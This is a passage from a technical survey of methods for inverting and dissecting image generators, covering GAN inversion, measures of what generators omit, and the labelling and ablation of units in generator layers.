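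Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to do the reconstruction. For each layer of a similar classifier, they trained a network $f$ that takes features $\phi$ as input and outputs an image, with the aim of minimising the average squared pixel error $\mathbb{E}\lVert x - f(\phi)\rVert^2$. The best possible answer to this problem is the average of all the images that could have produced the features:

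$$f(\phi) = \mathbb{E}[x \mid \phi]$$

If the features fit a red shirt and a blue one equally well, the pixel search will return one or the other, while the trained network will return a purple shirt. When the features leave an edge's position uncertain, the network blurs the edge, so the amount of blur indicates how much information the layer has discarded. The trained network takes about 5 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 seconds for the search.

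Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions from the deepest layers lost the original colours and positions. Dosovitskiy and Brox recovered the colours and the rough position of objects even from the last layer, which has one score for each of the 1,000 classes. Both used the same kind of classifier, so the features must have contained this information. Mahendran and Vedaldi's search probably missed it because the search stops once the features are close enough, and a large change in colour can alter the features only slightly.

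A trained inverter can also add things that the features do not contain. When Dosovitskiy and Brox trained one on descriptors computed from greyscale images, it often coloured grass, sky and sea correctly because it had learned their usual colours. A green lawn reconstructed from a classifier's last layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer encodes green. As a better test, they changed the hue of a photographed red apple to green or blue. The reconstructions from the last layer recovered the altered colour, and knowledge of ordinary apples is unlikely to have supplied the blue. Most of this colour information was in the small scores for wrong classes, since the reconstruction depended little on the five largest scores.

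They then let the training adjust the classifier's weights as well. Reconstructions from the deep layers became much sharper, which means those layers could hold more detail and the original classifier had lost it by learning to classify. In a GAN's generator, by contrast, every detail of the image has to come from somewhere in the features.

### Finding a latent code for a photograph

Generator inversion keeps the generator's weights fixed and looks for

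$$z^* = \arg\min_z \ell(G(z), x)$$

where $x$ is the target image and $\ell$ measures the difference between two images, by their pixels, by the features of a pretrained network, or by both. The difficulty is different from that of feature inversion. A classifier computes similar features for many images, whereas most images have no latent code at all. A progressive GAN's code has 512 numbers, and its 256×256 colour image has 196,608. As the code varies, the images trace out a surface of at most 512 dimensions in a space of 196,608, and a photograph will almost certainly lie off that surface. The search can only look for the nearest generated image.

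The most direct approach is gradient descent on the code. Creswell and Bharath (2016), in *Inverting The Generator Of A Generative Adversarial Network*, started from a random $z$ and repeatedly changed it to reduce the pixel error of $G(z)$. They tried this on small GANs trained on handwriting. A generator trained on characters from 30 alphabets could also reproduce most characters from 20 other alphabets, with an average pixel error between 0.020 and 0.045, depending on the version. Constraining $z$ to resemble the codes used in training did not reduce the error. They also point out that several codes may give the same image, particularly if the generator produces little variety.

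Creswell and Bharath's later paper of the same title, *Inverting The Generator Of A Generative Adversarial Network* (2018), used inversion to find what generators had failed to learn. It reconstructed photographs held back from training and compared the mean squared error of ordinary GANs, GANs trained with added noise, and Wasserstein GANs, which use a different measure of the distance between real and generated images.

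| Generator | Faces | Shoes | Handwritten characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | 0.118 | 0.059 | 0.588 |
| GAN with added noise | 0.109 | 0.029 | 0.305 |
| Wasserstein GAN | 0.042 | 0.020 | 0.082 |

The reconstructed images showed more specifically than the errors what the generators missed. The reconstruction of a red shoe left out its laces, and none of the three face generators could reproduce a face in profile. Creswell and Bharath call this mode dropping, meaning that the generator covers only some of the regions where training images are common. They distinguish it from mode collapse, in which different codes produce similar images, although many researchers use "mode collapse" for both.

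However, the reconstruction error depends on the search as well as the generator. Their algorithm starts from a single random code, and if the search gets stuck, the result looks the same as it would if the generator could not draw the target. Zhu, Krähenbühl and colleagues had encountered this problem in *Generative Visual Manipulation on the Natural Image Manifold* (2016) with a generator of the same general design, and needed more than 100 random starting codes per photograph to get a stable reconstruction.

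Zhu and colleagues wanted to edit photographs interactively, so they could not wait for 100 searches. They trained an encoder, a network $P$ that takes an image and outputs a latent code, by minimising the error of $G(P(x))$ over a collection of photographs while keeping $G$ fixed. The encoder needs only one pass per image. It can also apply what it learned from one handbag to the next, whereas each search starts from scratch. But its codes are rarely the best available, so their third method used the encoder's code as the starting point for a search. They tested all three methods on 500 photographs from each of five collections.

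| Reconstruction error | Shoes | Churches | Natural scenes | Handbags | Shirts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search from random codes | 0.155 | 0.319 | 0.176 | 0.299 | 0.284 |
| Encoder alone | 0.210 | 0.338 | 0.198 | 0.302 | 0.265 |
| Encoder, then search | 0.140 | 0.250 | 0.145 | 0.242 | 0.184 |

The search beat the encoder on four of the five collections, and combining the two did best on all five. On shirts, the combination reduced the search's error by about a third without any change to the generator, so a large part of that error had come from the search. The generator also contributes to the error. The shoe generator's error rose from 0.140 on shoes to 0.398 on handbags and 0.451 on shirts.

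Creswell and Bharath objected to using encoders for diagnosis, because an encoder may overfit its training images and a researcher may then blame the generator for the encoder's mistakes. They also rejected measuring the error with another network's features, as Zhu and colleagues did, because this brings in information from outside the GAN. Both objections are reasonable, but searching without an encoder also has problems. The survey *GAN Inversion* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) found that later methods still had to trade speed against accuracy. Encoders were fast but often lost details such as a person's identity, while searches were more faithful but much slower.

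### Counting the objects in generated scenes

In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) first measured how much of a generator's typical output shows people and fences. They then used inversion to test whether the generator could reproduce a particular person or fence. The first step doesn't use inversion, so a search that gets stuck can't distort its results.

They applied the segmentation network described earlier to 10,000 generated images and 10,000 training photographs, and recorded the number of pixels it assigned to each of 336 object classes. From these counts they calculated the mean area of each class, $\mu$, and the covariances between classes, $\Sigma$. With the subscript $g$ for generated images and $t$ for training photographs, the Fréchet Segmentation Distance (FSD) is

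$$\mathrm{FSD} = \lVert \mu_g - \mu_t \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_g + \Sigma_t - 2(\Sigma_g \Sigma_t)^{1/2}\right)$$

FSD uses the same formula as FID, but applies it to the areas of named objects instead of a classifier's activations. A poor FID is hard to trace to a specific fault, whereas with FSD a researcher can check the mean area for each type of object and find, for example, that the generated bedrooms have too few curtains.

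| Images compared with bedroom photographs | FSD |
|---|---|
| WGAN-GP, a Wasserstein GAN | 428.4 |
| Progressive GAN | 85.2 |
| StyleGAN | 22.6 |
| Another 10,000 photographs of bedrooms | 5.57 |

The last row gives the distance that comes from random sampling alone, and StyleGAN's distance was still about four times as large. On the class averages, WGAN-GP drew too little bed, curtain and cushion. StyleGAN got those right but drew too few doors, wardrobes and people. The progressive GAN drew too few people, cushions, carpets and lamps, and too little of several kinds of furniture. A progressive GAN trained on churches drew too few people, cars and fences.

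FSD is not very sensitive to the omission of small classes, because it squares differences in area. Suppose beds cover 20% of the average photograph and 18% of the average generated image, while people cover 0.3% of the average photograph and are missing from the generated images. Measured in percentage points, the beds contribute 4 to the first term and the people only 0.09. A generator could leave out dozens of small classes and still get a good FSD, so the class-by-class comparison is more useful for finding such omissions.

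The segmentation network also makes mistakes on photographs, and where it makes the same ones on generated images, they partly cancel out when the two are compared. But a shortage of person pixels could mean smaller people, or people too distorted for the network to label, rather than fewer people. Bau and colleagues examined individual photographs to find out what the GAN generates where a person should be.

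### Inverting only the later layers

Zhu and colleagues had inverted a shallow generator that made 64×64 images. Bau and colleagues tried the same three methods on the 15-layer progressive GAN for churches. They used 100 generated images as targets, so they knew the code that could reproduce each one perfectly. Searching from a random code did not accurately recover the code or the image. An encoder trained in the usual way did only slightly better, and starting the search from the encoder's output improved the results slightly more.

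They attribute this to local minima. Many codes are wrong, yet any small change to them increases the error. For example, the target might have a narrow tower on the left, while the current image has the same tower 40 pixels too far to the right. Moving the tower a few pixels left hardly changes the pixel error, because the two towers still don't overlap, but fading it into the sky reduces the error immediately. The search therefore fades the tower out and can no longer move it to the correct position.

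They solved this by searching for intermediate features instead of a latent code. In the notation of the first section, $G(z) = f(h(z))$, where $h$ is the first few layers and $f$ the rest. Their method, which they called layer inversion, searches for features $r$ from which $f$ alone reproduces the image. Cutting the generator after layer 4 lets the search adjust 32,768 numbers instead of 512. Each grid position has its own activations, so the search can add a tower on the left without removing the one on the right. This locality was a drawback in DGN-AM because nothing coordinated the separate areas, but here the target image coordinates them.

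The method has two stages. It trains an encoder to make a good first guess, and then refines the features for each image.

The encoder learns to undo the generator one layer at a time. Write $g_i$ for the generator's $i$-th layer, so that $r_i = g_i(r_{i-1})$. For each layer, a small network $e_i$ learns to recover the layer's input from its output by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert r_{i-1} - e_i(g_i(r_{i-1})) \rVert_1 + 0.01\,\mathbb{E}\lVert r_i - g_i(e_i(r_i)) \rVert_1$$

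The first term measures how closely features match the originals after passing forwards through the layer and back. The second measures the same for the opposite order, and has a small weight because recovering the input matters more. Training examples are unlimited, since any random $z$ gives a matching input and output for every layer. One small network inverts the later layers $f$ as a group. Bau and colleagues then chained the inverse networks together, from the image back to the code, and trained the whole chain a little further to obtain an encoder $E$.

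For a given image $x$, the second stage works as follows:

1. Compute the first guess $z_0 = E(x)$.
2. Run $z_0$ through the early layers, but add an adjustable perturbation $\delta_i$ after each one. With four early layers, $r = \delta_4 + g_4(\delta_3 + g_3(\delta_2 + g_2(\delta_1 + g_1(z_0))))$. All the perturbations start at zero, so the first reconstruction is simply $G(z_0)$.
3. Compute the image $f(r)$ and compare it with $x$, using both pixels and the features of a pretrained classifier.
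4. Change the perturbations to reduce $\ell(x, f(r)) + \lambda \sum_i \lVert \delta_i \rVert^2$, with $\lambda = 1$, and repeat from step 2.

The penalty matters because $\delta_4$ alone could turn $r$ into anything, including features that the early layers never produce. A perturbation to an earlier layer still passes through the later layers, which tend to turn it into something the generator might have computed. Penalising every perturbation steers the search towards an $r$ close to what some latent code would give.

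On the 100 generated images, the encoder's first guess produced layer-4 features that had a 95.5% correlation with the true ones, even though the code was inaccurate. After the search, both features and pixels matched with an accuracy above 99%. When Bau and colleagues searched over $z$ from the same first guess, the results looked realistic but differed noticeably from the targets.

They then applied the method to photographs containing the classes that the counts had shown to be underrepresented in generated images. The reconstructions of churches kept the building and left out the people in front of it. Even a large person was replaced by more of the surrounding scene, rather than by a smear or a distorted figure, and the parallel lines of a fence disappeared in the same way. Photographs of subjects that a generator had not been trained on gave stranger results. The bedroom generator turned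 a dining table with a white tablecloth into something like a bed with a white sheet. The church generator sometimes kept the overall geometry of a building but lost its architectural style.

### From a missing person to an inability to draw one

Bau and colleagues argued that a large gap between a photograph and its reconstruction revealed a limit of $f$, because their search was more than 99% accurate and so was unlikely to have caused the gap. Such a limit also applies to $G$. Given the features that $h$ would supply, $f$ can produce every image that $G$ can, so $G$ cannot draw anything that $f$ cannot.

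The first step is logically sound, but the claim that $f$ cannot draw the person is weaker, because it rests on a search that did not find features that would produce one. The accuracy figure comes from generated images, the same kind the encoder was trained on layer by layer. For these images, the search starts close to features known to exist. For a photograph of a tourist outside a cathedral, the first guess may be much further from the best features. Nobody knows what those features are, so nobody can measure how often the search misses them.

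The penalty adds to the doubt because it can make the search leave out an object that $f$ could draw. Suppose that drawing the tourist would reduce the image error by 0.5 but would require perturbations with a total squared size of 0.8. With $\lambda = 1$, the search will leave the tourist out. The reconstruction is the best compromise between resembling the photograph and staying near the first guess, so it is not necessarily the best image $f$ can make. Lowering $\lambda$ would test $f$ more fairly, but it would also allow features that no latent code produces, and a person drawn from those features would not be evidence of what $G$ can draw.

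So a failed reconstruction is evidence of an omission, but not proof. In this case the segmentation counts support it, because people were also scarce in 10,000 ordinary samples. But the counts measure how often the generator draws people, while inversion tests whether it can draw a particular one. A generator might be able to draw large figures from a few unusual codes and yet almost never do so.

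A successful reconstruction is even easier to misread. If the fence comes back intact, $f$ can draw it from some set of 32,768 numbers, but the full generator may be unable to produce those numbers. Its early layers compute them from only 512 numbers, so they can reach only a small fraction of the possible features. Bau and colleagues note that layer inversion therefore gives an upper bound on what $G$ can draw. For a lower bound, they suggest looking at $G(z_0)$ or at the result of a search over $z$, because the full generator produced those images. If the fence appears in $f(r)$ but not in $G(z)$, we still don't know whether $G$ can draw it.

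The way a GAN is trained may explain why it leaves people out rather than drawing them badly. Suppose that 5% of the training photographs contain a large person, and that a generator copies the other 95% perfectly but never draws anyone. Its images are then too common by a factor of 1/0.95. By the formula in the first section, the best possible discriminator gives them a probability of being real of 0.95/1.95, or about 0.49, barely below the 0.5 it would give a perfect generator's images. An image with a malformed person matches no training photograph, so the same discriminator gives it a probability near zero. A generator that cannot yet draw convincing people therefore does better by avoiding them.

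Rarity alone cannot explain which objects a GAN leaves out. Bau and colleagues note that the church photographs contain more people than fountains, yet the generator left out the people. They suggest that GANs skip classes that are too hard, and people may be harder to draw than fountains because their poses and clothes vary. Their paper leaves the cause open.

### Measuring omissions after 2019

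Many later measures replaced the segmentation network and its fixed list of classes with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. CLIP can score an image for any attribute a researcher can put into words. *Attribute Based Interpretable Evaluation Metrics for Generative Models* (2023) scores every training photograph and every generated image for attributes such as "beard", and computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of scores. A large divergence means the generator produces the attribute too often, too rarely, or with the wrong range of strengths.

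Lu, Kucherenko and colleagues (2026), in *RA-ClipScore*, found a flaw in how the 2023 method calculates the scores. The method subtracts the average of all the attributes' text vectors from each one. If there are only two attributes, the average lies halfway between their vectors, so subtracting it leaves two vectors that point in opposite directions. An image that scores high for "beard" must then score equally low for "glasses", whatever the face looks like. Lu and colleagues instead compare each attribute only with its own absence, using the prompts "This is a photo of" and "This is a photo without". When they added faces with artificially altered make-up or fringes to a set of real ones, the measured divergence rose steadily, whereas it stayed almost constant when they added unaltered faces.

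They applied the measure to generators trained on the same collection of faces, using 20 attributes and 50,000 images from each model. They included the latent diffusion model twice, with different numbers of denoising steps.

| Model | FID | Attribute divergence (×10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 2.94 | 2.25 |
| StyleGAN3 | 5.20 | 2.98 |
| Latent diffusion, 50 steps | 8.85 | 5.64 |
| Latent diffusion, 200 steps | 9.53 | 6.44 |

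Both columns rank the models in the same order, so the overall divergence adds little information beyond FID. The breakdown is more useful because it shows that bald heads contributed most to the diffusion model's divergence, and that more denoising steps widened that gap.

Lu and colleagues also compared where objects appear in generated and real images, by scoring small patches separately. On 1,000 classes of everyday photographs, the average gap between the two was 0.0136 for StyleGAN-XL, 0.0146 for a latent diffusion model and 0.0232 for BigGAN. BigGAN tended to draw electric guitars at a 45-degree slant, while real photographs show them in more varied poses. A gap can also arise because the generated images are more varied. StyleGAN-XL put rotary telephones in more varied places than photographers, who usually centre them.

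For text-to-image models, captions can partly replace the inversion used for GANs. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, took 10,000 captioned photographs from the web collection LAION-5B and had four diffusion models generate an image from each caption. This gave every photograph a generated counterpart without an inversion search, which can get stuck. To avoid a fixed list of objects, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the features of the vision model DINOv2 and used its 32,000 learned features as concepts. They scored each concept from 0 to 1 by comparing its prevalence in the two sets of images, with 0.5 meaning equally common. They called concepts scoring below 0.1 suppressed and those above 0.9 exaggerated.

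All four models tended to omit concepts. They suppressed bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents, among others, and exaggerated wood-textured backgrounds, palm trees and dark shadows under animals. Some omissions were specific to one model, such as the pans that Kandinsky often left out but the other three drew. The scores of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 correlated at 0.82, but those of version 1.5 and the two unrelated models correlated at only 0.41 and 0.46. The training data can hardly explain all of these differences, since all four models had learned from LAION-5B.

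Rare concepts had the largest discrepancies, perhaps partly by chance, because a concept that appears in only a handful of 10,000 photographs can easily be scarcer in another sample. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may not capture the rarest concepts, and that they cannot detect anything DINOv2 represents poorly. Captions are also an imperfect substitute for inversion. If a caption mentions a garden but not the bird feeder in the photograph, a model that draws a garden without a feeder has not necessarily failed.

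They describe earlier work on mode collapse, including that of Bau and colleagues, as concerned with whole images rather than single concepts. This understates what the 2019 paper did, since it had already counted individual object classes. The later work advances on it by covering more concepts and not requiring them to be named beforehand.

Most of these comparisons use the training data, or photographs like it, as the standard, so they cannot detect a bias that the generator has copied faithfully. *DIMCIM* (2025) examined how much of a text-to-image model's narrowness comes from its data. It measured which attributes appear when a prompt names only an object, such as "bowl", and compared the results with the training collection CC12M. The correlation across all pairs of objects and attributes was 0.85. For example, ceramic bowls were common and wooden bowls rare in both the photographs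 and the generated images. Flying birds were an exception, because they were fairly common in the training photographs but the model did not draw them when asked only for a bird. Adding more photographs of flying birds may therefore not be enough to fix the problem.

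## 2018: matching the units of a generator to visible objects

Counting the people and fences in generated scenes shows what a GAN draws, but not which units are involved in drawing them. Checking every unit by eye is slow, because one layer can have 512. Dissection automates the work by labelling each unit with the object class whose pixels best match the places where the unit is active.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues first matched units to visible objects in image classifiers, in *Network Dissection* (2017). They fed a classifier photographs in which people had outlined objects, parts and materials, and compared the outlines with each unit's activations. A generator doesn't take photographs as input, and nobody has annotated the images it produces. For *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues therefore used a segmentation network to mark the objects in the generated images.

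### Scoring a unit against a class

For a unit in layer 4 of a progressive GAN, the procedure is:

1. Generate an image from a random latent code and record the unit's 8×8 feature map on the way.
2. Enlarge the map to the size of the image by interpolating between its cells.
3. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map exceeds a threshold.
4. Run the segmentation network on the finished image to get a mask for each class, such as "sofa".
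5. Compute the IoU of the unit's region with each mask, using areas added up over many images.
6. Label the unit with the class that scores highest.

Write $r_u^{\uparrow}$ for the enlarged map of unit $u$, $t$ for the threshold and $s_c(x)$ for the mask of class $c$ in image $x$. The score is then

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_z\left|(r_u^{\uparrow} > t) \wedge s_c(x)\right|}{\mathbb{E}_z\left|(r_u^{\uparrow} > t) \vee s_c(x)\right|}$$

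Suppose the images have only 4×4 pixels and the unit has a 2×2 map. In the first image, the map has the values 9 and 7 on the left and 2 and 1 on the right. Copying each value into a 2×2 block, which is simpler than interpolating, enlarges the map to the size of the image. A threshold of 5 then marks the left half of the image, and a tree fills six of those eight pixels. In the second image, one block has the value 6, but there is no tree. The third image has a tree of eight pixels, but the unit is inactive.

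| Image | Unit's region | Tree | Shared | Covered together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 12 | 14 | 6 | 20 |

The IoU is 6/20, or 0.30. A score this size can therefore come from a close match in one image, a false alarm in another and a complete miss in a third.

### Two rules for the threshold

Raising the threshold in this example to 6.5 would remove the false alarm and increase the IoU to 6/16, or 0.375. The score therefore depends on the threshold, which the two main papers on generators chose differently.

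In 2018, Bau and colleagues set a separate threshold for each pair of unit and class, choosing the one that maximised the information quality ratio, $I/H$. Here $I$ is the mutual information between whether the unit's map exceeds the threshold at a pixel and whether that pixel belongs to the class, and $H$ is their joint entropy. The ratio is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if each determines the other. In the example, it is 0.03 at a threshold of 5 and 0.10 at 6.5, so 6.5 is the better of the two. Bau and colleagues chose the thresholds on a separate set of images, so that a unit could not score well merely because its threshold suited the test images.

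*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) gives each unit a single threshold, set so that the unit's activation exceeds it at 1% of all positions across all images. The 2017 work on classifiers had used 0.5%. This rule is simpler, but it limits the score for large objects. If a class covers 20% of all pixels, a region of 1% that lies entirely inside it has an IoU of only 0.05. Scores from the two papers are therefore not comparable.

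The two papers also used different cut-offs. The 2018 paper counted a unit as matching a class if the IoU was above 0.05 and the pixel accuracy above 0.75, while the 2020 paper required an IoU of at least 0.04. Both IoU cut-offs look lenient, but the 2018 one is much easier to reach by chance. If a random region covers 10% of pixels and a class also covers 10%, they share 1% of pixels on average and together cover 19%, which gives an IoU of 0.053. The two masks also agree on 82% of pixels, so the pair would pass both 2018 tests. A random region covering 1% of pixels has an expected IoU of at most about 0.01 with any class, so 0.04 is at least four times the chance level. However, with a region that small, a class covering more than a quarter of all pixels can never pass.

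Bau and colleagues found that, for classifiers, changing the cut-off changed how many units counted as matched, but the ranking of networks stayed stable. Comparisons between layers or models are probably more reliable than any particular count of units.

### Objects in the middle layers

In a generator of dining rooms, unit 65 of layer 3 matched tables with an IoU of 0.34. The tables differed in colour, material, shape, viewpoint and clutter, so the unit's activity does not depend on one fixed pattern of pixels. In a generator of living rooms, unit 37 of layer 4 matched sofas with an IoU of 0.29.

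Many other units matched the same objects. Bau and colleagues found that 31 of the 512 units in the dining-room layer matched tables or parts of tables, and 65 of the 512 in the living-room layer matched sofas. The 65 sofa units might handle different kinds or parts of sofas, or they might largely duplicate each other. IoU cannot distinguish these possibilities, because it scores each unit separately. Some labels named only part of an object. The conference-room generator had separate units for people's heads and bodies, and the kitchen generator had units for the legs of tall stools.

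Units at different depths matched different things. In the living-room generator, almost no units in layer 1 matched anything, apart from two that tended to match the ceiling. Many units in layers 4 to 7 matched objects and their parts. From layer 10 onwards, units mostly matched materials, edges and colours. The 2020 paper found a similar peak at layer 5 of a kitchen generator, where 19 units matched whole objects, 41 matched parts, one matched a material and six matched colours. In a scene classifier that Bau and colleagues dissected with the same thresholds, the number of object classes peaked in the last convolutional layer instead. A classifier's last layers can represent objects because it only has to name the scene, whereas a generator's last layers have to produce pixels.

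The large number of part units in the kitchen generator may partly reflect how parts were labelled and matched. Most of the available part labels came from cutting the box around each object into top, bottom, left and right halves, so a "part" may be just the upper half of an oven. The 1% rule also favours small classes. If a unit's region lies inside the upper half of an oven, its IoU is higher with that half than with the whole oven, because the half has a smaller area. This can't be the whole explanation, since the classifier's last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes and only 22 parts under the same rule.

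The near-absence of matches in layer 1 may also be due more to the method than to the layer. Each cell there covers 64×64 pixels, which is too coarse to follow the outline of most objects. The segmentation network has no label for room layout, which early layers could well control.

Yang, Shen and Zhou (2019), in *Semantic Hierarchy Emerges in Deep Generative Representations for Scene Synthesis*, found evidence that StyleGAN's early layers mainly set a scene's layout, its middle layers the objects, and its later layers the lighting and colour scheme. They used classifiers to score generated scenes for layout, objects, and attributes such as indoor lighting. For each property, they fitted a boundary between the latent codes of images with and without it, then moved codes across the boundary and measured how much the property's score rose. StyleGAN feeds the code into every layer, so they could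 also see which layers mattered for each property. Their method doesn't match units to masks, so it doesn't share the weaknesses of IoU. The results agree with dissection on the middle and later layers, and suggest that dissection misses the early layers' role in setting the layout.

### More matches as the images improve

Bau and colleagues also used dissection to compare three versions of the progressive GAN. The second version gave the discriminator a statistic on how much the images in a batch vary, which helps it detect when the generator produces too little variety. The number of different objects, parts and materials that units matched rose by more than 40%. The third version added the normalisation step described earlier, and the number of matched units rose by 19%. They also dissected a bedroom generator at several points during training and found that the number of matched units,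 the number of classes and the average IoU all increased.

Bau and colleagues interpret the increase during training as the generator gradually learning the structure of a bedroom. But the images improved at the same time, and better images are easier to segment, so some of the increase could come from more reliable masks.

Errors in the masks can also create matches that make no sense. In the less realistic bedrooms from WGAN-GP, the segmentation network mislabelled distorted regions as sky, ground and buildings, and units received those labels. To filter out such units, Bau and colleagues computed an FID for each one. They generated 200,000 images, took the 10,000 that activated the unit most, and compared them with 50,000 real photographs. Ignoring units with an FID of 55 or more removed the spurious labels. But it also left those units unexplained, and they may be the ones that most interest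 a researcher trying to find out why a generator fails.

### Comparing the labels with people's descriptions

To check the labels, Bau and colleagues asked people to describe all 512 units in layer 4 of the living-room generator. Each person saw the images that activated a unit most, with the active regions highlighted, and described the regions in one or two words. Each unit received five to nine descriptions.

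| Result | Units |
|---|---|
| Examined | 512 |
| At least half of the descriptions used the same word | 201 |
| Of those 201, dissection gave a label with an IoU above 0.05 | 154 |
| Of those 154, the label was the same word people had used | 104 |
| Of those 154, most raters in a second study accepted the label | 149 |

Most of the differences in wording were small, such as "ottoman" for "sofa" or "painting" for "picture". Raters accepted almost 97% of the automatic labels, but this figure covers only units that people had already found easy to name. The method gave an acceptable label to 74% of all 201 such units. The study did not test labels for the other 311 units, which make up more than half the layer. A lenient cut-off would cause the most labelling errors among those units, because a unit with no clear meaning can still have a best-matching class.

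An earlier test on the classifier AlexNet gave less favourable results. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, because the available colour and texture labels described few of its units well.

Raters rejected five labels for the living-room generator. For one unit, people who saw the top 20 images wrote "sofa", while dissection, which used 1,000 images, chose "ceiling". The highlighted regions in the top 20 were mostly sofas, but across the larger sample the unit was active on ceilings more often. Neither label is simply wrong, since "sofa" describes the unit's strongest activity and "ceiling" its more usual activity.

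In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divided the activations of each classifier unit into ranges, from weak to strong, and labelled each range separately, allowing combinations such as "cat or dog". Units received different labels in different ranges, and lowering the usual threshold made some categories of label more common and others rarer. They conclude that labels based only on the highest activations give a partial view of a unit. The 1% rule for generators has the same limitation, because it ignores what a unit does at the other 99% of positions.

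### Concepts without a label

Of the 201 units that people described consistently, 47 received no confident automatic label. One of these, unit 11 of layer 4, was active on white bars along the top and bottom of the image. Some training photographs presumably had such letterbox bars, and the generator had learned to reproduce them. The bars are easy to see in the unit's top images, but the segmentation network has no class for them. An unlabelled unit may therefore have a clear meaning that the network's classes don't cover.

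One way to avoid a fixed list is to describe units in free text. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) presents MILAN, a system that learned from people's descriptions of about 20,000 units, including 8,736 from two BigGAN generators, one trained on objects and one on scenes. For each unit, MILAN takes the 15 images that activate it most, with their active regions, and looks for a description that fits them better than it fits units in general. On four classifiers, its descriptions were closer to people's than the labels from dissection, with similarity scores of 0.31 to 0.38 against 0.21 to 0.25. This comparison favours MILAN somewhat, because it had learned from descriptions written in the same style. It also made mistakes that a fixed list would not. For example, people described one BigGAN unit as "sea life", but MILAN described it as "similar color patterns".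 And because it uses only 15 images per unit, it would probably have described the unit that is active on both sofas and ceilings only as "sofa".

Newer segmentation networks accept any list of words, so a researcher can add a missing class without training a new network. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, used one to label 512 units of a scene classifier and compared these labels with ones based on human outlines of the same photographs. 86% of the labels were the same in the weakest of five activation ranges, but only 56% were in the strongest, which dissection normally relies on.

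Many of the differences were only in naming, such as "CD player" from one method and "video player" from the other. Others were errors, such as vertical tanks that the segmentation network labelled as arcade machines. When La Rosa and Gilpin added "shop window" to the list for a unit that seemed to respond to shop fronts, the unit's IoU increased. But they found that the network still handled abstract patterns poorly, so a unit for letterbox bars might remain unlabelled even with "white bar" on the list.

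They also show how misleading a high score can be. When they labelled the units of a bird-species classifier using photographs of everyday scenes, one unit matched "pool table" with an IoU of 0.328, nearly as high as the table unit in the dining-room generator. The classifier's training images contained no pool tables. Dissecting a generator on its own images avoids this particular problem, because those images show what the generator draws.

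### Windows without the window unit

A unit can be labelled accurately even if the generator can draw the object without it. Bau and colleagues examined unit 314 in layer 5 of the kitchen generator, which matched parts of windows. They compared 800 generated images in which windows filled more than 5% of the area with 800 in which they did not. Predicting a large window whenever the unit's highest activation exceeded 8.03 was right 78.2% of the time. The unit is therefore a useful indicator, but many images had large windows even when it was inactive. Other units can presumably draw windows too, but Bau and colleagues could investigate this only by switching units on and off.

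Xu and Zheng (2021), in *Linear Semantics in Generative Adversarial Networks*, looked for information about objects in all the units together. They enlarged every feature map in the generator, except the final image, to full resolution. This gives each pixel a long list of activations, $X$, and they computed a score for each class as a weighted sum of these:

$$S = T X$$

The matrix $T$ has one row of weights per class, and each pixel receives the class with the highest score. They fitted $T$ to the output of a segmentation network on 51,200 generated images and tested it on another 10,000. For progressive GANs, the average IoU over classes was 33.2% for bedrooms and 51.3% for churches. A nonlinear method reached 34.3% and 53.0%, so the weighted sum is nearly as accurate. In StyleGAN2, fitting $T$ to only 16 labelled images achieved 78.3% of the full result for bedrooms and 73.5% for churches.

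Although a weighted sum of many units works this well, there is still reason to label single units. In the classifier AlexNet, single units matched nameable concepts much more closely than random combinations did. Bau and colleagues showed this in their 2017 paper by replacing the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of them. The mixtures were a rotation of the original activations, so they contained the same information, and a matching change to the next layer would leave the classifier's output unchanged. Yet the number of different concepts they matched fell by 80%. The weights in $T$, however, are not random, because Xu and Zheng chose them to predict each class. A combination that predicts windows well may include units that merely tend to be active in the same images.

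## 2018 to 2020: switching units off and on to see what they cause

To find out whether a unit helps to draw the objects it matches, researchers change the unit and compare the pictures. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) had already tried this with a classifier of 365 kinds of places in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. When they switched off a unit that responded to beds, overall accuracy barely changed, from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Earlier researchers had looked only at overall accuracy and had warned that studying such selective units could be misleading. The equivalent mistake with a generator would be to measure only how much the whole image changes, so Bau and colleagues measured the change in one class of object at a time.

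### Ablation, insertion and the average causal effect

Choose a set of units $U$ in one layer and a set of positions $P$ on that layer's grid. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues override the generator there in two ways. Ablation forces the chosen activations to zero, and insertion forces them to a high constant $k$. With $\bar r$ for the activations left alone and $f$ for the later layers, the resulting images are

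$$x_a = f(0, \bar r), \qquad x_i = f(k, \bar r)$$

Each unit's constant depends on the class. For doors, it is the unit's average activation at positions where the generator draws a door, with more weight on grid cells that the door fills.

Write $s_c(x)$ for the share of the image that the segmentation network labels as class $c$. The average causal effect of the units on that class is

$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_a)]$$

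Suppose trees normally cover 20% of the pixels in a generator's images. They cover 8% when a set of units is switched off and 35% when the same units are switched on. The average causal effect is 35 − 8 = 27 percentage points. To compare common classes with rare ones, Bau and colleagues divide by the normal area, which gives 27/20 = 1.35. Ablation contributes 0.60, because it removes 60% of the tree area, and insertion contributes the other 0.75.

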